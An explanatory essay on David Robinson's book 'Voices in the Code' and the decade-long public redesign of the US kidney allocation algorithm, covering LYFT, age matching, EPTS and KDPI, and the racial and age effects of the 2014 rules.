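# David Robinson's "Voices in the Code" and the redesign of US kidney allocation

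## The book and how kidneys were allocated before 2003

*Voices in the Code* (2022) is a book by David G. Robinson about the software that ranks patients for donated kidneys in the United States. It describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and public officials spent about ten years arguing over that software and rewriting it. Their new rules, the Kidney Allocation System, took effect in December 2014. Robinson had no background in medicine and wrote the book with other software in mind, such as the programs that advise judges on bail, assign children to schools or sort job applicants.

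Robinson is a lawyer by training. With the computer scientist Harlan Yu, he founded Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that helps civil rights groups deal with the software that courts and welfare offices use. During those years he also taught a seminar at Georgetown Law called "Governing Automated Decisions", and most of its cases were failures. Two students looked for a case that had gone better and found organ allocation. Robinson told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he wanted them to write it up, but both were about to start practising law. A couple of years later he left Washington for Cornell University to pursue the idea himself, and he worked on the book there from 2018 to 2021. By the time it came out, he was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and taught at Apple University, which trains Apple's employees.

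The students chose kidney allocation because the process seemed to have gone relatively well. The case can therefore show that public involvement in such software is possible, but it is much less useful for judging how often it works.

Robinson drew on interviews with participants, unpublished archives and the scholarly literature. By the spring of 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), he had read medical papers, federal statutes and allocation policies and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee behind the new rules. In a talk later that year at Data & Society, a research institute, he said there were thousands of pages of documents that he could not have begun to understand without talking to the people involved.

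Robinson asks how people without technical training can share in the moral choices that important software contains. Scholars and legislators have made many proposals, but they have few worked examples. In an interview with his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, titled *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he sorts the proposals into four practices, all of which kidney allocation used in some form. Participation means giving the people who live under a system a voice in setting its rules. Transparency means letting outsiders see what the system does, which for Robinson includes explaining it in plain language, because most people can't learn anything from source code alone. Forecasting means working out and publishing a rule's likely consequences before anyone adopts it. Auditing means having someone other than the operator check in public, after adoption, whether the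 system works as it should.

### Why medical facts do not settle the choice

A person whose kidneys have failed can go on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood for about 12 hours a week, or receive a transplant. Dialysis keeps people alive, but Robinson says 20% of patients die in the first year. Nearly all transplant candidates can expect to live longer with a new kidney. When he gave his 2020 talk, more than 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and the national system was placing roughly 15,000 a year from deceased donors.

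The software runs a new match for each kidney, though people call the system a waiting list. It ranks the possible recipients, and the offer goes to their medical teams in that order until one accepts. Blood type, immune compatibility and distance all reduce the number of candidates, but many people who could benefit from the same kidney remain.

In an invented example, two candidates could both use the same kidney. One is 30, has spent a year on dialysis, and would live 15 years longer with the kidney than without it. The other is 60, has spent six years on dialysis, and would gain five years. Utility, in this debate, means the total benefit gained from the supply of kidneys, usually counted in years of life. By that measure the kidney should go to the 30-year-old, who would gain ten more years than the 60-year-old. Equity means giving candidates a fair chance regardless of how much each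 would benefit. It might call for a coin toss, or for giving the kidney to the 60-year-old, who has waited longer. Further medical tests on the two candidates would not settle whether utility or equity should decide.

### The Seattle committee

Doctors faced this choice over dialysis machines before they faced it over organs. Dialysis first worked in occupied Holland during the Second World War, but each session needed a new place to insert the needle, and patients ran out of places after about a month. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, got around this by designing a U-shaped Teflon tube, or shunt, that could stay in the arm. A machinist named Clyde Shields received the first one in March 1960, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. The shunt let patients return for dialysis for years. Scribner had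 four machines, and calls from dying patients and their doctors overwhelmed his staff.

His solution was to have doctors decide who was medically eligible and a committee of citizens choose among those patients. The blog post *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) quotes part of an excerpt from the book in which Robinson describes the committee members as seven laypeople. But Shana Alexander's 1962 article in *Life* magazine, which made the committee famous, lists a surgeon among the seven, along with a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official and a labor leader.

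Two kidney specialists briefed the members in the summer of 1961 and gave them no guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of them said afterwards. The members drew up their own list of factors to weigh, including age, sex, dependants, income, net worth, education and future potential. Alexander printed one of their discussions, reconstructed from the members' recollections, in which five patients competed for two places. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labor leader reckoned that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. The committee chose the churchgoer and the father of six.

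Alexander's report shows that medical and ethical decisions were less clearly divided between the doctors and the committee than in Robinson's account. The doctors advised the committee to turn away everyone over 45 on medical grounds. They also advised it to turn away children, partly on medical grounds and partly for the moral reason that accepting a child could mean rejecting a parent with children to support. Most of the selection took place before a file reached the committee. Alexander wrote that only one patient in 50 counted as suitable for the treatment. Christopher Blagg, a director emeritus of the Seattle centre, estimates that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60 of them.

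The *Life* article caused revulsion. Critics saw a middle-class committee choosing people like its own members, and two scholars wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Later reporting suggested that the committee had also favoured white applicants. Robinson acknowledges all this but still admires the committee because it treated the choice as a moral one and let people other than doctors make it. He also traces the public's role in kidney allocation back to Seattle. The resemblance is clear, but the more direct cause is probably federal law, which requires the allocation network to let the public comment on its criteria.

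Congress ended the rationing of dialysis in 1972 by paying for it through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. This worked because the money bought more machines, but it did not increase the supply of kidneys.

### The 1984 Act and the bodies that run allocation

For a long time there was little need to ration kidneys from strangers, because few such transplants lasted. Surgeons knew how to do the operation, but the recipient's immune system usually attacked the new organ. The first lasting success was between identical twins. In the early 1980s, the drug cyclosporine made it possible to hold back the immune attack, so a single kidney could suit many people unrelated to the donor.

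Congress responded in 1984 with the National Organ Transplant Act, which barred the sale of organs and called for a national computer system to match them to patients "in accordance with established medical criteria". Robinson emphasizes that phrase because medical criteria cannot pick one recipient from many who would benefit. Federal regulations issued in 2000 added that the network must allocate organs equitably, make the best use of them and avoid wasting them. These requirements cover both equity and utility but do not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

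The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the Act created, sets allocation policy. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, ran the OPTN under federal contract throughout the redesign. A separate body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), analyses transplant data and simulates proposed rules. Robinson treats it as the system's forecaster and auditor.

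Specialist committees draft the OPTN's policies, and its board votes on them after public comment. The bylaws that Robinson showed in his 2020 talk reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. With a quarter of the seats, they would need support from other members to carry a vote.

### Tissue matching and race

At first the allocation rules relied heavily on tissue matching. Cells carry proteins called human leukocyte antigens (HLA), which can provoke an immune attack when they differ from the recipient's own. The rules covered six of them, two each of the types A, B and DR. Candidates ranked higher when fewer of the donor's antigens were foreign to them. Ayres, Dooley and Gaston (1993) pointed out in *Unequal Racial Access to Kidney Transplantation* that a patient who shared all of a donor's antigens got the kidney even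 if others had waited longer. Otherwise, a close match could earn up to 10 points, while each year of waiting earned half a point, so 10 points equalled twenty years on the list.

No rule mentioned race, but antigen frequencies vary with ancestry, so matching tended to pair donors and recipients of the same race. The donor pool looked like the general population and was mostly white, but Black Americans were overrepresented among people who needed kidneys. In the talk, Robinson put their rate of kidney failure at about three times the white rate, and *Improving Access to HLA-Matched Kidney Transplants for African American Patients* gives their share of the waiting list as 31%, compared with 12.4% of the population. A Black candidate was therefore less likely to match the kidneys on offer and had more competition for those that did match.

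Whether this was justified was partly a factual question about how much matching helped. Robinson says that a perfect match makes a transplant last much longer, but that the evidence for partial matches is much weaker. He suspects that doctors were tempted to give the antigens more weight than they deserved because relying on a laboratory result spared them an openly ethical judgement. Many of the physicians and nurses who pushed to reduce that weight were African American. In 1993 the OPTN set up a committee on minority affairs, which, according to the American Society of Transplantation, focused at first on kidneys.

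Better anti-rejection drugs made it easier to defend reducing the priority for tissue matching. According to Smith, Biggins and colleagues (2012), in *Kidney, Pancreas and Liver Allocation and Distribution in the United States*, the OPTN dropped the points for matching A antigens in 1995 and those for B antigens in May 2003. Studies of the 2003 change found that it narrowed but did not close the racial gap in transplant rates, and that it did not reduce the survival of transplanted kidneys. If so, the B points had limited Black candidates' access to transplants while providing little medical benefit. The priority for perfect matches remained even after the 2014 reform, and Keith and Lessmann (2026), in *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?*, find that it is still highly biased against minority candidates.

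### The rules in 2003 and what was wrong with them

This is roughly how the rules worked in the second half of 2003, leaving aside patients who needed two organs at once and some extra priority for children and people who had donated a kidney.

1. Candidates with no mismatched antigens came first, even if they lived far from the donor.
2. Everyone else came in geographic order. The kidney went first to candidates in the donation service area where it was recovered, a fixed local zone, then to the surrounding region (there were 11), then to the whole country.
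3. Within each group, points set the order. A candidate earned one point for each full year of waiting, plus up to one more for place in the queue. A good match on the DR antigens added at most two points. Candidates whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys received four.

The best DR match was now worth two years of waiting, so time on the list determined most people's priority. Nobody had planned for this, and OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* describes waiting time as gradually becoming the main factor as the weight on tissue matching fell.

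Waiting time counted only from when a patient joined the list, and a patient could join before needing dialysis once kidney function had fallen far enough. Patients who saw specialists early therefore began collecting points early, while those who reached a transplant centre after three years on dialysis generally got no credit for those years. In a panel discussion transcribed by Hendrix (2023) in *Voices in the Code*, Robinson says that the patients who benefited were, relatively speaking, white. The move from matching to waiting time therefore reduced one disadvantage for Black candidates but gave more weight to another.

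The OPTN's board ordered a full review of the system in 2003, according to the 2012 proposal, or in 2004, according to OPTN's earlier *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), which dates the public hearings that followed to 2005. The debate came to focus mainly on mismatches between how long a kidney was likely to last and how long its recipient was likely to live. An older patient might receive a young, healthy kidney and die with it still working, while a young patient might receive an older kidney, outlive it and return to the waiting list. By 2008, the recipient's death with a working kidney had become the most common way for a transplant to end.

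The hearings turned up other problems. Hospitals discarded many usable kidneys from older or less healthy donors because the procedures for placing them were slow. Access varied widely with blood type and where a patient lived. Candidates could not predict when an offer would come, which made it hard to keep their medical tests up to date. The number of people waiting for a kidney alone rose from 28,757 in 1996 to 76,502 in 2008, and a growing share of them were over 50. The number of deceased donors rose by only a third between 1996 and 2005.

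There was also no agreement on what the rules were for. The liver rules aimed to reduce deaths on the waiting list, and the lung rules added survival in the first year after transplant. The liver goal was a poor fit for kidneys because it would have left patients who stood to gain a great deal from a transplant on dialysis until they deteriorated. American Medical News (2005) also reported the objection that putting the sickest first penalised people who had looked after their health. In 2004 the board asked the subcommittee running the review to examine a different aim, the extra years of life that each transplant would bring.

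## Two rejected proposals, 2003 to 2011

The board's request led to a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. LYFT is the extra survival a statistical model predicts for a candidate who gets a kidney instead of staying on dialysis. OPTN's Kidney Transplantation Committee spent about five years trying to build new rules around LYFT, then about two years on a plan to match kidneys to recipients by age, and gave up both. In his talks, Robinson describes a patient's speech at a public meeting as turning the debate against LYFT, but OPTN's documents suggest that the speech was only part of the reason the committee dropped it. The committee dropped the age-matching plan mainly because of legal advice.

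### How LYFT worked

In September 2008 OPTN published a request for information, in which it described the plan in detail and asked doctors, patients and the public for comments. The calculation for each candidate had three steps.

1. Estimate how long the candidate would live after a transplant, including any years back on dialysis after the kidney failed.
2. Estimate how long the same candidate would live on dialysis without ever getting a transplant.
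3. Subtract the second figure from the first. Each year on dialysis, in either figure, counts as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it.

Each estimate was a median, the point at which half of a group of similar patients would still be alive. The model used the candidate's age, weight for height, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis, among other things. The committee left out sex and insurance status. It also left out race, partly because hospitals might not record it consistently.

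LYFT was one part of a larger score. The other main parts were the candidate's years on dialysis and a donor profile index (DPI), an early form of the Kidney Donor Profile Index. The DPI ran from 0 for the kidneys likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. Leaving aside up to four extra points for candidates with antibodies against many donors, the formula was:

score = 0.8 × (1 − DPI) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × DPI) × years on dialysis

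For the best kidneys, LYFT therefore had a weight of 0.8 and dialysis time a weight of 0.2. For the worst kidneys, LYFT had a weight of 0. The table applies the formula to two candidates, using invented numbers.

| | Candidate aged 25 | Candidate aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a working transplant | 14 | 8 |
| Later years back on dialysis | 10 | 1 |
| Years on dialysis without a transplant | 15 | 6 |
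| LYFT | 14 + 8 − 12 = 10 | 8 + 0.8 − 4.8 = 4 |
| Years already on dialysis | 1 | 6 |
| Score for the best kidney (DPI 0) | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Score for a middling kidney (DPI 0.5) | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Score for the worst kidney (DPI 1) | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The 25-year-old comes first for roughly the best 43% of kidneys and the 60-year-old for the rest. For the very best kidney, one year of LYFT counts as much as four years on dialysis, so the 60-year-old would need 25 years on dialysis to make up the six-year gap in LYFT.

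The committee gave dialysis time at least a fifth of the weight because it worried that young candidates who could count on getting a deceased donor's kidney quickly would stop asking relatives to donate. Some evidence supported this worry, since living-donor transplants to children fell after an earlier rule gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35.

### The arguments over LYFT

The case for LYFT rests on the utilitarian premise that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it. Rules based on waiting time lose years of life whenever they send a kidney to someone who gains less from it than another patient would, but people can apply those rules without considering the loss.

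LYFT also favors the patients who would gain the most from a transplant, who are not necessarily the healthiest. Because the formula subtracts expected survival on dialysis, it gives higher priority to people who would die soon without a transplant. Young people with type 1 diabetes, for example, tend to do badly on dialysis and well after a transplant. They would score highly on LYFT but could lose out under a rule based only on survival after the transplant.

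The main objection is that older people nearly always have fewer years to gain, and they can't change that. A related objection is that people whose health is poor because they had poor access to care could then lose priority for a kidney as well. For example, someone who developed heart disease after years without a regular doctor might gain less from a transplant. Robinson says that LYFT's recipients would generally have been wealthier, whiter and younger, with fewer other illnesses.

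The 2008 forecasts support only part of that description. The share of kidneys going to Black recipients was forecast to rise from 32.5% to 37.7%, and the white share to fall from 47.4% to 41.1%. OPTN wrote that no other system it considered had raised the minority share as much, and that this was one of the deciding reasons for choosing the plan. Much of the change probably came from the dialysis component, which counted years on dialysis before a patient joined the list. Robinson may be right about the earlier, purer version of LYFT. The worry about illness fits the 2008 version better, since the share going to people with diabetes aged 50 or over was forecast to fall from 20% to 12%.

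### The Dallas forum and Clive Grawe

The purer version was presented at a public forum at an airport hotel in Dallas in February 2007. It would have given most kidneys to candidates in order of LYFT alone, but kidneys from older or less healthy donors would still have gone mainly by waiting time. Hundreds of people came, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors.

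SRTR showed them a simulation of who would gain and who would lose. According to Robinson, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, while the share for people in their fifties would have fallen by roughly half.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, spoke at the forum after lunch. He was the first speaker that day without a medical degree or a doctorate. Grawe had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and was close to needing dialysis. He had run marathons and seen doctors regularly for decades. He argued that the plan would punish him for having looked after himself, because he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if his kidneys had failed when he was young. His daughters had inherited the disease and faced the same problem.

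This is a good argument against treating LYFT as a measure of what people deserve. It less clearly defeats the case for LYFT, because Grawe had already had decades with working kidneys, which a 25-year-old on dialysis would never get. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson 2013) describes a similar split among bioethicists. Some think allocating kidneys by expected survival is unfair to older candidates, while others think fairness may itself require helping everyone reach a reasonable age.

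### What ended LYFT

In his 2020 talk at Data & Society, Robinson said that the attempt to use an algorithm that only maximised life-years ended after the Dallas meeting, following Grawe's appeal. Two years later he gave a more cautious account, in which debate over LYFT lasted until 2009 and LYFT failed partly because of objections like Grawe's.

The later version fits the documents better. The Dallas meeting does seem to have ended the plan to rank candidates by LYFT alone. In the 2008 request, OPTN wrote that this plan gained more years of life than any other but greatly reduced transplants for older candidates, and so failed to balance utility with fairness. OPTN also reported that candidates wanted their priority to rise as they waited. In response, the committee added dialysis time but kept LYFT.

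The revised plan would still have moved many kidneys to younger people. The forecast share for those aged 18 to 34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the share for those aged 50 to 64 fell from 37.8% to 29.5%. The committee put this plan forward 19 months after the Dallas objection, which suggests that the objection was not decisive.

LYFT was also a main topic at a second forum, held in St. Louis in January 2009, according to slides that UNOS (2013) prepared for the OPTN board. Patient groups and professional societies took part. *Final Analyses for Data Requests from the OPTN Kidney Transplantation Committee* (Wolfe, Leichtman and colleagues, 2010) records that the committee voted to examine alternatives only after hearing these groups' feedback.

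In 2012 OPTN said it had dropped LYFT as too complex, because a candidate's priority could change greatly from one offer to the next. The two invented candidates, for example, swap places as the quality of the kidney falls. Hospitals need up-to-date medical tests for whoever is likely to get the next offer, and they feared they could not keep everyone's tests current under LYFT.

I don't think complexity was the whole story.

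Wolfe and colleagues report that when the committee compared alternatives in August 2009, its members talked at length about the age distribution and the balance between equity and utility. The formula probably failed because of its complexity, while concern for older patients limited what could replace it.

### The 2011 concept document

Participants in St. Louis had suggested age matching as a simpler approach. The committee had already tested a strict version that ranked candidates by how close their birth dates were to the donor's. By 2008 it had rejected that version because age alone does not account for conditions such as diabetes, and because donors tend to be younger than candidates, which left older people with fewer chances.

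It now returned to age matching in a looser form. The concept document of February 2011 divided kidneys into two groups:

- The best 20% of kidneys would go first to the 20% of candidates with the best scores for estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS). This was longevity matching.
- The other 80% would go first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. A kidney from a 45-year-old, for example, would go first to people aged 30 to 60.

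The age band gave priority to candidates within it but excluded no one. In the version SRTR simulated, a kidney that no one in the band accepted was offered to other local candidates before anyone outside the area.

American Medical News' *Kidney transplant plan would give preference to younger patients* (2011) printed the committee's forecast of how the shares would change.

| Recipient's age | Current rules | 2011 concept | Change in percentage points |
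|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 5% | 5% | none |
| 18–34 | 11% | 18% | up 7 |
| 35–49 | 27% | 31% | up 4 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 35% | down 6 |
| 65 and over | 16% | 11% | down 5 |

This plan was milder than LYFT, but it would still have taken transplants from older people. According to the forecast, the share for people aged 65 and over would have fallen by almost a third, and more than 1,100 kidneys would have moved from people over 50 to younger recipients. This contradicts Robinson's description of the plan in his talks, where he says it kept everyone's chance of a kidney about the same and changed only which kidney they got.

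The size of the loss is uncertain because the simulation assumed that hospitals would keep accepting and refusing the same kinds of kidney. Committee members expected many hospitals to accept lower-quality kidneys for older patients if better ones became harder to get, which would have reduced the loss. SRTR tried to model this, but Wolfe and colleagues left the results out because the method still had problems.

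### The response to the concept document

Richard Formica, a kidney specialist at Yale and a member of the committee, defended the plan to American Medical News. He said that a 30-year-old could use all 12 years that a kidney from an 18-year-old donor might last, while a 75-year-old would probably die after five. He thought it was ageist to deny the kidney to the younger patient, who would then need a second transplant. The committee estimated that the average recipient would gain 5.4 years of life under the plan, up from 4.9.

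*The New England Journal of Medicine* published two commentaries on kidney allocation in March 2011. In one, *Improving the Allocation System for Deceased-Donor Kidneys*, Alan Leichtman, Keith McCullough and Robert Wolfe estimated that survival after a transplant had fallen by 18 months since 1995. Leichtman told American Medical News that the current rules were wasting "hundreds of thousands of potential years of life" and that survival matching deserved serious consideration. All three had a view on how to use the kidneys and had also worked on SRTR's simulations for the committee, though that doesn't make the simulations' forecasts wrong.

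The other commentary was *Risk, Prognosis and Unintended Consequences in Kidney Allocation*. Lainie Friedman Ross, a medical ethicist at the University of Chicago, also raised unintended consequences, telling American Medical News that younger patients might stop seeking living donors. She called the plan discrimination against older people, and she distrusted the simulations because they were national, while the supply of kidneys and the number of candidates varied widely between areas. Formica replied that even the favoured 20% would have to wait, so they would probably take a living donor's kidney if they could get one. The earlier fall in living donation to children partly supports Ross's worry, though children had stronger priority than these adults would have had.

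The American Society of Nephrology (2011), which represents kidney specialists, supported the new measure of kidney quality and the principle of matching kidneys to recipients by expected survival. But it objected to the sharp cutoff at 20%. It wrote that the survival models could separate candidates with very different prospects but could not precisely rank candidates with similar ones. Two nearly identical patients could therefore fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and get very different priority.

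The society preferred a continuous ranking by the extra survival each candidate would gain, partly to help young people with diabetes. This was close to LYFT, which the committee had abandoned two years earlier. The society also wanted to count time on dialysis before listing as waiting time, and to redraw the local zones. The median time to a transplant ranged from 26 days to more than eight years, depending on zone and blood type.

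Others saw the plan as a compromise. The MDedge editorial *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* called it much better than LYFT but noted that it would still move transplants from older patients to younger ones.

### Why age matching fell

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include transplant centres. Eidelson identifies the exception that mattered here, which allows a programme to take age into account when this is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective that Congress wrote into law. Under the regulations, a programme can use age in place of another characteristic if age is a reasonable measure of that characteristic and measuring the characteristic directly is impractical.

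The 15-year band did badly on this test. In November 2011 the committee told the board about the government's advice, which Eidelson quotes. The advice was that candidates 16 years older or younger than a donor were not "substantially clinically different" from those 14 years older or younger, so the cut-off looked arbitrary. The government did not object to age as one factor in EPTS, where it stood in for problems such as heart disease, which OPTN's data did not adequately capture.

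Eidelson finds this distinction puzzling. EPTS also creates a cut-off, and someone who just misses the top 20% might have qualified if they were a year younger. EPTS may predict survival better than age alone, but that is because it includes other factors, and those factors don't justify including age. Eidelson suspects that officials deferred to the score because it looked more medical. A more charitable explanation is that openly sorting people by age sends a worse message about the value of older people's lives.

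Eidelson is right that both rules are arbitrary at the margin, but they differ in practice. Under the age band, a healthy 61-year-old would rank behind a 59-year-old with diabetes for a 45-year-old donor's kidney. A survival score would at least take the diabetes into account.

Accounts differ on who raised the objection. OPTN wrote that it received feedback about the Act in August 2011, consulted legal experts and dropped the plan because people might perceive it as age discrimination. In KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, John Friedewald, the transplant physician who chaired the committee, named the Department of Justice and said the committee gave up the idea after hearing that it "could constitute age discrimination and be illegal". Eidelson names the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services.

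The health department seems the most likely source. It oversees OPTN and wrote the regulations under the Act, and Eidelson was working from the committee's report to its own board. The Justice Department may also have advised. Either way, the committee acted on legal advice, not a court ruling, so nobody knows whether age matching would have survived a lawsuit.

Besides the legal opposition, there were concerns about age matching in the public comments, alongside general agreement with longevity matching for some kidneys, as Friedewald reported in his slides for the board that November, *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2011). The committee dropped the 15-year band and kept the priority for the best 20% of kidneys, which Friedewald told the board would stand up to legal scrutiny.

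## The system adopted in 2014 and what has happened since

In September 2012, the committee published a full proposal that included the priority for the best kidneys. OPTN's board approved it in June 2013, and the Kidney Allocation System took effect on 4 December 2014. Waiting time remained the main factor for most kidneys. The larger changes were in how the system counted waiting time and treated the patients who were hardest to match.

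### How the rules work

Every kidney first gets a KDPI score, which combines ten facts about the donor, such as age, height, diabetes, blood pressure and cause of death. The weights came from a statistical model of nearly 70,000 transplants between 1995 and 2005. A KDPI of 90% means the kidney has a higher estimated risk of failure than 90% of those recovered the year before. Each of the four KDPI bands has its own order for offering kidneys to patients, simplified here from OPTN's 2012 proposal.

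| KDPI | Order of offers, after the hardest-to-match candidates and perfect tissue matches |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | Past living donors; local children; local adults in the top 20% by EPTS; other local adults; then the region and the country |
| 21–34% | Past living donors; local children; local adults; then the region and the country |
| 35–85% | Past living donors; all local candidates; then the region and the country |
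| 86–100% | Adults in the local zone and the region together; then the country |

Longevity matching applies only in the top row, and even there a local adult outside the top 20% comes before an adult in the top 20% who lives in another zone. Patients who need a second organ along with the kidney come before everyone in the table.

Points determine the order of candidates within each group. As before, a candidate earns one point per year of waiting, now counted by the day, and up to two for a good DR match. The other points are mainly for having antibodies that rule out donors. Pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant can leave a patient with antibodies that would attack most donors' kidneys. The percentage of donors ruled out is called the CPRA (calculated panel-reactive antibody). In 2010, candidates with a CPRA of 100% received 0.09 compatible offers a year, or about one every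 11 years, while candidates with no such antibodies received about 17 a year.

The old rules gave four points to everyone with a CPRA of 80% or more. This was too generous to candidates at 80–84%, who were getting transplants at more than twice the rate of people without antibodies, and it did almost nothing for those at 100%. The new scale gives 2.46 points at 80–84%, 50.09 at 99% and 202.10 at 100%. Points don't help if no compatible kidney turns up nearby, so candidates at 100% also get first claim on compatible kidneys from anywhere in the country, and those at 99% on kidneys from their region.

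### How much age still matters

For a candidate without diabetes, the EPTS formula is:

raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the candidate has had a transplant + 0.130 if the candidate is not yet on dialysis

The age term is zero for anyone under 25. Diabetes adds 1.262 to the score and reduces the other weights. OPTN then converts the raw scores to percentile ranks, and patients in the lowest 20% get priority for the best kidneys.

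A healthy 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.305, which ranked at 18% in 2012 and so qualified. A 25-year-old with diabetes and two years on dialysis scores about 1.50, which did not qualify. LYFT avoided this weakness because it also included how badly such patients do on dialysis.

Age still dominates. OPTN's slides for the June 2013 board meeting give the share of each age group that would qualify.

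| Candidate's age | Share in the top 20% by EPTS |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 80.6% |
| 36–45 | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0% |

At 56, the age term alone comes to 1.46, which is already too high for a candidate to get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. The committee told the board that the proposal had no hard age cutoffs, and the rules don't mention one, but for these kidneys the formula had much the same effect as a cutoff in the mid-fifties. That supports Eidelson's doubts about the legal distinction between EPTS and the 15-year age band.

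Some commenters also questioned how well EPTS predicts survival. Given two recipients, it correctly predicts which one will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding every other factor in OPTN's data would raise this only to about 71%. The committee replied that the score only had to sort people into two broad groups. This did not address the American Society of Nephrology's earlier objection about patients close to the line between those groups.

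### What the compromise cost

The slides also compare the designs the committee had considered over the years, using SRTR's simulations.

| Design | Life years gained annually | Kidneys going to recipients aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

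Giving up national sharing lost 8,232 life years and raised the share of transplants going to people aged 50 or over by 19 percentage points. Moving from LYFT to the 2011 plan, which combined age and longevity matching, lost another 10,571 life years and raised that share by 17 points. Dropping the age band on legal advice lost 6,843 more and raised the share by only 6 points. At about 11,000 transplants a year, the end of national sharing lost about four life years for each transplant that moved to the older group, the end of LYFT about six, and the end of the age band roughly ten. These figures are rough because the designs differed in other ways too, but the concession made for legal reasons appears to have lost the most life years per transplant moved.

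In *The Kidney Allocation System*, Friedewald, Samana and colleagues called the loss of life years perhaps the biggest compromise in the design. They said the aim was to preserve equity for recipients of all ages.

The figure of 8,380 years probably overstates what the adopted rules achieve. It measures the total time recipients would live after their transplants, and that total rises whenever a younger person replaces an older one, even if the younger person would also have lived longer on dialysis. OPTN's 2012 proposal also estimated how much longer recipients would live than if they had stayed on the waiting list, and the median rose only from 5.01 to 5.27 years per transplant. Multiplying that increase by the number of transplants, as OPTN did to reach 8,380, gives a gain of about 2,100 years.

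### Counting from the start of dialysis

The main change for racial equity was in how waiting time is counted. A patient who joins the list after starting dialysis now gets credit from the first day of dialysis, rather than only from the day of joining.

Suppose one candidate joined the list three years ago, when her kidney function fell below the threshold, and started dialysis a year later. Another started dialysis six years ago, but nobody referred him to a transplant centre until last year.

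| | Joined the list early | Joined the list late |
|---|---|---|
| Years since joining the list | 3 | 1 |
| Years on dialysis | 2 | 6 |
| Waiting points, old rules | 3 | 1 |
| Waiting points, new rules | 3 | 6 |

The new rules put the late joiner first, but the woman keeps the point she earned before dialysis, so early care still gives some advantage.

Doctors in two of OPTN's 11 regions opposed the change because they thought it would remove the reason to refer patients promptly. Some committee members also did not want patients with years of uncounted dialysis to jump ahead of people who had sought a transplant early, and the committee considered capping the credit at, for example, four years. Others replied that patients delay for many good reasons and that the rules shouldn't reward motivation. The committee rejected a cap after finding that it would hurt minority candidates most.

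### The 2012 public comment

OPTN took comments on the proposal for 12 weeks. OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) records 225 responses, of which 121 were in favour, 96 were against and 8 gave no opinion. Nine regions supported the proposal, one wanted amendments and one opposed it.

Among the opponents, 43 worried about access for older candidates, and 29 mentioned polycystic kidney disease, which Clive Grawe had. People with the disease usually reach kidney failure in their fifties, often in otherwise good health, so they tend to be just too old for the best kidneys. Sixteen comments criticised the EPTS model, eight opposed the dialysis credit, and eleven supported keeping "paybacks", an old rule that required an area that received a shipped kidney to send one back later.

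The fair comparison is between simulations of the old and new rules, in which patients with polycystic disease received 910 and 830 transplants respectively, a loss of 80. The committee instead compared the new figure with the 830 transplants these patients had actually received in 2010. It left EPTS as it was. People over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list and would get 52% of the kidneys, which the committee considered "a fair compromise".

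It did change some technical rules:

- The draft required every candidate to agree to a maximum KDPI. Doctors said patients would struggle to give informed consent to such a new measure, so the final rules required consent only for kidneys above 85%.
- The draft let patients with blood type B, many of them Black or Asian, receive kidneys from certain type A donors if their antibodies against type A were below a national threshold. The final rules let each hospital set its own criteria.
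- The final rules removed children from the EPTS ranking. According to Israni, Salkowski and colleagues, in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States*, this made room for about 700 more adults in the top 20%.

At this stage, narrower objections from people who worked in transplantation led to changes, but the most common objection did not. But older patients had already won their largest concessions in earlier rounds, and the committee used the life-years table to argue that it had conceded enough.

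### Transplants by race after 2014

Transplant rates rose by 19% for Black candidates and 13% for Hispanic candidates between the 23 months before the change and roughly the first 10 months after it, according to a study described by Medical Xpress (2016). Taylor Melanson and colleagues at Emory University followed the waiting list from June 2013 to September 2016, a period with 34,133 transplants. They found that the gaps in monthly transplant rates narrowed by 0.29 percentage points for Black candidates and 0.24 for Hispanic candidates (HealthDay, *Kidney allocation system cuts racial disparities in transplant*, 2017).

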